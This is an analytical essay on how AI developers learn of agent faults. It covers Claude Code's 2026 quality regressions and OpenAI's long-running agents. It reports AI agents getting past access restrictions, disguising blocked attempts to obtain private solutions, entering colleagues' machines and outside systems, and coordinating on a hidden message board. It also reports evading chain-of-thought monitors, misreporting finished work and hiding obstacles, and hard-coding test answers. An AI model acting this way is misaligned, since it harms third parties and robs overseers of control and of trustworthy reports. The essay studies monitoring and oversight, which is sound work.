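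Staff probably did meet this fault. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code on 31 March. A programmer's blog post, *What we can all learn from the Claude Code source* (2026), found that the instructions for Anthropic's employees had the same two limits two weeks before customers got them. *Claude Code Leaked Source Code Analysis* also found the limits, with a note that they reduced Claude's output by about 1.2%. Neither post is official, but both fit Anthropic's statement about weeks of testing.

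Perhaps nobody raised an alarm partly because the harm was small. Anthropic later measured a 3% drop on one evaluation. If Claude's success rate fell from 80% to 77%, an engineer who gave it ten tasks a day would see an average of 2.3 failures a day instead of two, a difference nobody would notice. A company would need to compare about 3,000 tasks with the limit and 3,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting such a drop.

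The limit may also have done less harm in the staff version, which had instructions the public one lacked. According to *What we can all learn from the Claude Code source*, employees' copies included instructions to run tests before reporting that work was finished and never to claim that failed tests had passed. For larger changes, they also used a second agent to try to break what the first had built. The public version instead included an instruction to be extra concise. Anthropic has said the limit hurt quality in combination with other changes to the prompt, so it could have damaged customers' results without affecting those of staff. This is a guess, and Anthropic may have altered the public prompt between the leak and 16 April.

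There was a sensible reason for the difference. Ralabs' *What Anthropic accidentally taught us about building with AI* interprets it as a way to test more ambitious instructions on staff and release them once the data support them. But during the trial, staff use a Claude with stricter orders to be honest about its work, so they are likely to see fewer false claims of success than customers do and to complain about them less.

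Anthropic found the harm while investigating customers' complaints, by removing one line of the prompt at a time (ablation) and running a wider set of tests than before. It withdrew the limit on 20 April. InfoQ mentions a Reddit user who said the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after that. This is compatible with Anthropic's account, because the public version already had a general instruction to be concise in March.

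### Reports that engineers could reproduce

Anthropic credited its customers with the repairs, thanking those who had used /feedback, a command for reporting problems from inside Claude Code, and those who had posted specific, reproducible examples online.

Anthropic depends on such reports partly because of its own privacy rules. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that these rules limit how far its engineers can look into customers' conversations, especially ones that nobody has reported.

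Vaguer complaints were much less useful. Anthropic began looking into reports in early March but at first could not tell them apart from the usual complaints. Anthropic took about five weeks to reverse the first change.

Claude Code may also have recorded dissatisfaction that customers never reported. *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026), another reading of the published code, found that the program flagged prompts containing swearing or phrases such as "this sucks". A separate frustration detector ran only for staff. Anthropic could have learned early from a jump in flagged prompts that something was wrong, though not what. Anthropic doesn't mention the flags in its account of the faults.

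### The audit of 6,852 sessions

The best-known complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. In early April, she posted a long analysis on GitHub, where Anthropic takes bug reports, saying Claude could not be trusted with complex engineering. She said every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences, according to TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'*. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes her hope that Anthropic would fix the problems. She was using both voice and exit, since her team had reportedly already moved to another supplier.

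The GitHub user benvanik published the text of the analysis in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). Claude wrote the analysis from benvanik's records of 6,852 sessions between 30 January and 1 April, which contained 234,760 actions such as reading or changing a file.

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
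| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 actions | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These details are much more useful than an impression that Claude had got worse, because they describe a habit, editing a file without reading it first, that an engineer at Anthropic could look for in other sessions. Laurenzo also complained that Claude ignored instructions, and that it claimed to have finished work that it had not, which is a matter of honesty.

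The audit is less convincing about causes. Most of the fall in reading happened in February, before any of the three changes that Anthropic has admitted. The audit attributed the fall to a cut in how much Claude reasoned. It estimated that most of this cut had happened by late February, and said that Anthropic then made it invisible by hiding the reasoning from users. Cherny replied that hiding the reasoning changed only the display. He attributed the February fall to a change on February 9 that let the model decide how much to reason. Some readers took a later post by bcherny as an admission that the model was sometimes reasoning too little, but Anthropic didn't list this among its three faults.

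benvanik's own work had changed too. He went from running at most three sessions at a time to running five to ten or more, across ten projects. The percentages in the table imply that his good period contained only about 1,160 edits, against some 14,900 in the period after 8 March. He also wrote a script that caught Claude trying to stop early or disown a failure. It went off 173 times in 17 days, and the audit gives the earlier total as zero. But he added each phrase to the script after Claude had used it, so the zero may partly mean that the script wasn't yet looking.

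The audit put a good deal of pressure on Anthropic, whether or not its diagnosis was right. Newspapers and technology sites covered it, Cherny answered it in public, and Anthropic restored high effort within days. Outsiders can't tell how much of that was Laurenzo's doing, since Anthropic named no individual and other customers were also complaining. Nolan quotes one of them, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who had set effort to the maximum and still found Claude sloppy and repetitive. The bug that discarded reasoning might explain his trouble, since the lower default didn't apply to him.

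### Cancellations during a boom

Several customers announced that they were leaving. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reported that some had already cancelled, and that others felt "gaslit" because Anthropic had at first implied that customers were at fault. OpenAI's Codex was an obvious alternative, and OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.5, on the day that Anthropic published its explanation. Anthropic had not published figures for its subscribers or active users, so the number who left is unknown.

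Anthropic's revenue shows no sign of an exodus. In a note on 29 May, Willison (2026) collected the company's statements of its run rate, which is roughly the latest month's revenue projected over a year. The run rate was $14 billion on 12 February, more than $30 billion on 6 April and more than $47 billion in May. It grew by more than half between April and May, when customers were angriest.

Growth on that scale could hide many departures. If 100,000 subscribers paying $200 a month had all left, the run rate would have fallen by $240 million, or about 1.4% of the $17 billion it gained between April and May. Hirschman described firms that don't notice exit because they pick up each other's dissatisfied customers. A firm whose market is expanding this fast may miss departures because newcomers outnumber the people who leave.

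The way Anthropic calculates the figure makes it an even poorer guide. According to a Reuters Breakingviews report that Willison quotes, Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage by 13, multiplies monthly subscription revenue by 12, and adds the two. Customers who pay by usage spend more when Claude has to redo its work. The bug made Claude Code process the same text repeatedly, so it may have slightly raised revenue from some of the customers it annoyed.

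None of this proves that many people left without it showing in total revenue. Perhaps few left, and those who did were unusually vocal. Even if many left, only outsiders would have had to judge from the total, because Anthropic can count its own cancellations every day. Anthropic has also analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, covering October 2025 to April 2026, so it could see who stopped using the tool.

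A growing subscriber total can hide a rise in churn. In a hypothetical example, a company with a million subscribers gains 150,000 new ones a month and normally loses 4% of its existing ones, so it grows by 110,000. If a fault raises the loss to 6%, the churn rate has gone up by half, but the company still grows by 90,000.

For Claude Code, the most useful figures would be weekly cancellations among people who had subscribed before March. The bug affected only those who went back to idle sessions. If cancellations after 26 March rose more among people who often did this than among people who seldom did, the bug probably drove some of them away. Anthropic would have to check that the two groups' cancellation rates hadn't already been diverging. A business can keep its contract and move half its work to Codex, so for businesses Anthropic could compare what its February customers spent in February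 and in May. Willison expected the company's filing for a stock-market listing to confirm its revenue, but total revenue would not show whether existing customers had left or cut their spending.

With sales rising so fast, lost subscriptions can't have worried Anthropic much. That hardly mattered for the bug, because the company gained nothing by leaving it in place and mainly needed to know where it was. The effort setting is a harder case because less reasoning uses less computing capacity, which many customers suspected Anthropic was short of. The company denied that it ever degrades its models on purpose, but admitted that demand had stretched its infrastructure. If the customers were right, Anthropic had something to gain from medium effort and gave it up anyway. It was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public and had built its reputation on being more open than its competitors,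 so a long public quarrel with its best-known users would have hurt it regardless of sales.

### Similar trouble in 2025

Anthropic had faced similar problems in August and early September 2025, when three faults in the systems that run Claude made its answers worse. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes removed the most likely next word from the model's choices.

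Much of Anthropic's explanation in 2025 also applied in 2026. The 2025 faults overlapped and produced contradictory reports, the company's evaluations missed them, and the first complaints looked like normal variation. Anthropic relied on users to help isolate the causes and mentioned no warning from staff. It promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its live systems.

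Those promises addressed faults in Anthropic's servers, so it isn't surprising that they didn't prevent faults in Claude Code's own software and prompt. Anthropic did start investigating sooner the second time. In 2025, it waited until late August to look into complaints that had begun early that month, whereas in 2026 it was already investigating in early March. Customers still waited about seven weeks after the first change for a full explanation, as Rajesh Jethwa, a software consultant, told the technology site LeadDev.

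### Whether more staff now use the public version

In April 2026, Anthropic promised that a larger share of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. This should expose them to more of the problems customers meet, but it might not have caught that spring's faults. Engineers had tested the public version for the bug and missed it because of the display change. In the case of the length limit, staff on the public version would have received the new combination of instructions on the same day as customers.

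Other promises seem better suited to such faults. Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the system prompt. It also said that any change that might make Claude less capable would go through a trial period and then be released gradually, so that a fault would reach a few customers before everyone else.

Some of this had happened by July. In the interview with Willison, Shihipar said the system prompt now had an owner who had to approve every change, and that different models got different prompts. For the newest models, the team had cut the prompt by 80%, partly because strict rules could confuse Claude when they clashed with what the user wanted. Wu said the team still wasn't completely confident that a change to the prompt would improve results.

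There is less evidence on staff use. Anthropic still tests new features on its staff first, and employees testing them are not using the public version. Anthropic could have staff do both by dividing them between the two versions or having them take turns, but neither Wu nor Shihipar described such an arrangement. Shihipar also said that staff were running Claude Code on a rewritten version of Bun, the software underneath it. Willison later found that customers had apparently been getting the rewritten Bun since 17 June, so that difference between the staff and public versions did not last long.

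Anthropic hasn't published the share of its staff who use the public version, before or after the promise. The monthly share of staff sessions run on that version would show whether the company kept the promise. To judge whether staff use made a difference, readers would also need a count of the faults staff caught in those sessions before customers reported them.

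## OpenAI's long-running agents: misbehaviour that does not trouble the user

Claude Code's customers complained in spring 2026 because their own work went wrong. But an agent can also misbehave while giving users what they asked for, which leaves them no reason to complain or cancel. OpenAI encountered several such cases in the first half of 2026, during limited internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. The company paused access, changed the model and its safeguards, and let some staff use it again.

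### What the agents did, and who noticed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, posted on 20 July 2026, is the main account of the episode. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction. The new model, which had recently disproved a conjecture in geometry, often kept looking for a way around it.

In one case, the model found a real improvement while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only to Slack, but under the contest's rules, entrants submit them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access, then posted its result there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries credited it. One of the six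 came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest.

In another case, the model was working on a problem when it noticed that other systems had submitted private solutions, and it tried to obtain them. When an automated scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing and tried again. It said so openly in both its reasoning and its comments to the user.

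| What the model did | Who had reason to mind | Who or what noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Published a result that it was told to keep on Slack | OpenAI | OpenAI doesn't say, though the post was public |
| Tried to obtain other systems' private solutions | Whoever relied on the evaluation | A scanner blocked the first attempt, but OpenAI doesn't say who noticed the rest |
| Tried to enter machines belonging to other employees | Those employees | OpenAI doesn't say who first noticed, and its new monitor missed such conduct in a later test |

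OpenAI credits "limited, monitored" use with revealing the problems. It doesn't say whether a user complained, a colleague noticed the results, or an automated monitor raised an alert, so the episode is weak evidence that staff complaints reveal such problems. In the second case, the model had described its own conduct, so the user could have reported it, but people who leave an agent running for hours may not read all its comments.

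OpenAI doesn't say how long the pause lasted. It had announced the geometry result about two months before 20 July, and by that date it had been restoring access for several weeks. If the pause began after the announcement, and "several weeks" means at least three, it lasted no more than about six weeks. But it could have begun before the announcement.

### Why a satisfied user doesn't complain

Exit and voice both start with someone who notices a fault and minds it. In both OpenAI cases, someone other than the user had reason to object. The researcher whose agent entered the speedrun got a better training method, and anyone whose agent used a private solution would have got a correct answer.

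The usual signals, such as user complaints, can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose users give an agent 1,000 tasks, and 100 of these run into a restriction. A cautious agent stops at all 100, while a persistent one breaks the restriction in 60 cases and finishes the work. If one user in five complains about an unfinished task, the cautious agent gets 20 complaints and the persistent one gets 8.

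| | Cautious agent | Persistent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished | 900 | 960 |
| Restrictions broken | 0 | 60 |
| Complaints about unfinished work | 20 | 8 |

Following users' preferences about the persistent agent would make the model's behaviour worse. A manager who saw only the first and last rows would release it. Cancellation data and an A/B test would probably also support releasing it, just as an A/B test supported the flattery that users liked in GPT-4o.

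Flattery harms the user who enjoys it, and that user may eventually find out. When an agent harms someone else, its user can know all the facts and still be content. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality, such as smoke from a factory drifting over a town where none of its customers live. The customers have no complaint about the product, and the townspeople can't take their business elsewhere because they were never customers.

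People harmed by an agent can complain if they know what happened and whose agent did it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that keeping close track of agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". Others may have had neither his public platform nor a well-documented break-in to point to. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It isn't public how many of them already knew.

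Some users would mind a great deal. A business whose agent breaks into a supplier's systems could lose the supplier or end up in court, which gives it a reason to complain. But until the business learns of the intrusion, it has a finished task and no sign that anything is wrong.

Inside a lab, the user and the person harmed often have the same employer. When an agent tries to enter a colleague's machine, or publishes a result the company wanted to keep private, the company is harmed even if the user is delighted. Its managers therefore have a reason to stop the agent that they wouldn't have if the same thing happened between two strangers. Dogfooding has this advantage even if users don't complain about their own tool. The advantage only covers harms inside the company, so it would not have protected Hugging Face.

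### A fault that users could see

The best-known misbehaviour of coding agents in 2025 was easier for users to catch. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, sometimes wrote code to pass tests instead of solving the problem. For example, a model asked for a program to sort any list might write one that only stores the right answers for the three lists in the test.

The user would be pleased at first because all the tests passed, but the program would then fail on a fourth list and the user would have to repair it. Programmers complained about the habit in public and often included the offending code, so Anthropic could easily see what they meant.

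When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, it said that by its own measurement both new models were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to take such shortcuts on tasks that especially invite them. Users' complaints may not have caused the improvement, since Anthropic had noticed the habit in its own tests and described it when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But because a program that works only in tests is of little use to anyone, users and Anthropic both wanted the habit fixed.

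Later models still have related faults. In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo of AMD complained that Claude said it had finished work when it had not. OpenAI's model also took a shortcut when it looked for private solutions, but a copied solution would have worked, so the user might never have found anything to complain about.

### Monitoring in place of complaints

OpenAI made four kinds of changes before it restored access to its long-running model. It turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and found that the model then behaved well for longer. It gave users easier ways to inspect what an agent had done. It also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of an agent's actions, because a sequence can be harmful even if each step looks harmless.

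The second change suggests that some of the misbehaviour came from a lack of capability, since the model had lost track of its instructions. Users would probably complain about that too, at least when the forgotten instruction mattered to them.

To check the monitor, OpenAI re-ran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It gave no figures, and the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier actions in the re-runs. One missed action was a command that would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it ran and did no harm, but OpenAI's low severity rating for the attempt is debatable.

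The monitor can pause an agent and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This works well if the user hadn't noticed the problem, but less well if the user wants the result and the harm would fall on someone else, because the user then has little reason to stop. OpenAI has been adjusting the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions. As with Claude Code's pauses, users will probably report unnecessary interruptions more often than missing ones.

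Monitoring also has to cover the agents that misbehave. Fortune reported in August that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had worked together for months beforehand, leaving notes on a message board. OpenAI's employees didn't know the board existed, so they could not complain about it. OpenAI said it had always monitored its agents closely, but only for the "highest risk workloads". For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI said it monitored every agent's full sequence of actions and its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. It also introduced an alignment evaluation that a model had to pass before staff could use it.

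On 20 September, an agent in a training run that should have been offline reached a public chatbot. A training run has no customers, and often no employees using the model, so there was no user to be dissatisfied. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company stopped the run only about two and a half hours later. Stopping it still required someone with the authority to act on the alert.

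OpenAI then paused training and other work with its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it assigned teams of agents to try to break out of its restricted environments, and repaired the flaws they found. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

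Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research (a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems), also found weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

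Monitors may also become less reliable as models improve. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He expects such monitoring to lose most of its value in the cases that matter. He accepts that, for now, a monitor with access to both a model's reasoning and its actions could catch serious misconduct.

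### GPT-6.1 Astra, which customers never received

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, citing The Wall Street Journal, that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests, the model misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking.

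OpenAI delayed the model before any customer could use it, so no customer could have left because of it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the concerns to the company's researchers, whose job was to look for such problems.

Customers might well have liked GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said it was less "lazy" than before, meaning less likely to ease off when a task became difficult, and described a trade-off between persistence and staying within its authority. Customers would have noticed this persistence more readily than an unauthorised step, especially if the model's report left that step out. A trial could have shown that they preferred the new model, as a trial of the GPT-4o update did.

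The decision fits the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o episode. It doesn't prove that the company now gives its testers' judgement more weight, because this time the testers had test results, not just an impression that something was off.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's risks, has a section on "blocker deception". According to the passage thezvi quotes, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

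This is close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. The published comparison is with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still have been a large improvement on GPT-6.1. But OpenAI evidently decided that the remaining fault was acceptable, and customers are poorly placed to question that decision, because an agent that fails to mention an obstacle leaves them without their best clue that something is missing.

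### Whether the market was behind it anyway

A defender of the market argument could say that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 because it expected customers to leave, and that a company can respond to exit before it happens. Businesses are unlikely to give an agent access to their accounts once they have read that it exceeds its authority and misreports its actions, and OpenAI could lose many contracts at once after a single bad incident.

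OpenAI had plenty of reasons of this kind. In August, it and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and investors dislike unexpected liabilities. OpenAI later postponed its listing, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that it was still raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The organisations its agents had intruded on might sue, and OpenAI was already facing lawsuits over GPT-4o.

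Governments were also putting pressure on AI companies. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that in June the administration had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, and called this the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. A news report republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office described a bill that would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their models, and noted that the European Union had gained powers to inspect models before release and fine their developers. The day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, OpenAI announced that it was shelving GPT-6.1.

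These pressures probably did influence the decision, but only the fear of losing customers supports the original argument. That fear is strongest for faults that customers would discover and dislike. Lawsuits and regulation exist largely because customers don't bear the harm done to other people, and a developer that behaves well to avoid a fine is responding to the regulator, not to the market.

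Competition could also have pushed OpenAI the other way. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August, Anthropic had just insisted its own safeguards were good enough for it to carry on, and Axios noted that the two companies might release models on different schedules. Customers who wanted the most capable agent could have gone to whichever company released one first.

The earlier pause in internal use is harder to attribute to outside pressure, because it came before the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI apparently didn't announce it until after restoring access. Fear of a future scandal may have contributed, but the model had exposed OpenAI's research and tried to enter its employees' machines, so OpenAI would have had reason to stop the model even if it had never planned to sell it.

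Fear of consequences also depends on somebody finding out. If the user is content and the person harmed doesn't know whose agent was responsible, the developer's monitoring records may be the only evidence. Careful monitoring helps a company that expects lawsuits to prevent harm, but it also creates records that a court could order the company to hand over, which gives it a reason to monitor less closely. Reviews by outsiders such as METR and Redwood can weaken that incentive, provided that the company doesn't choose which records they see.
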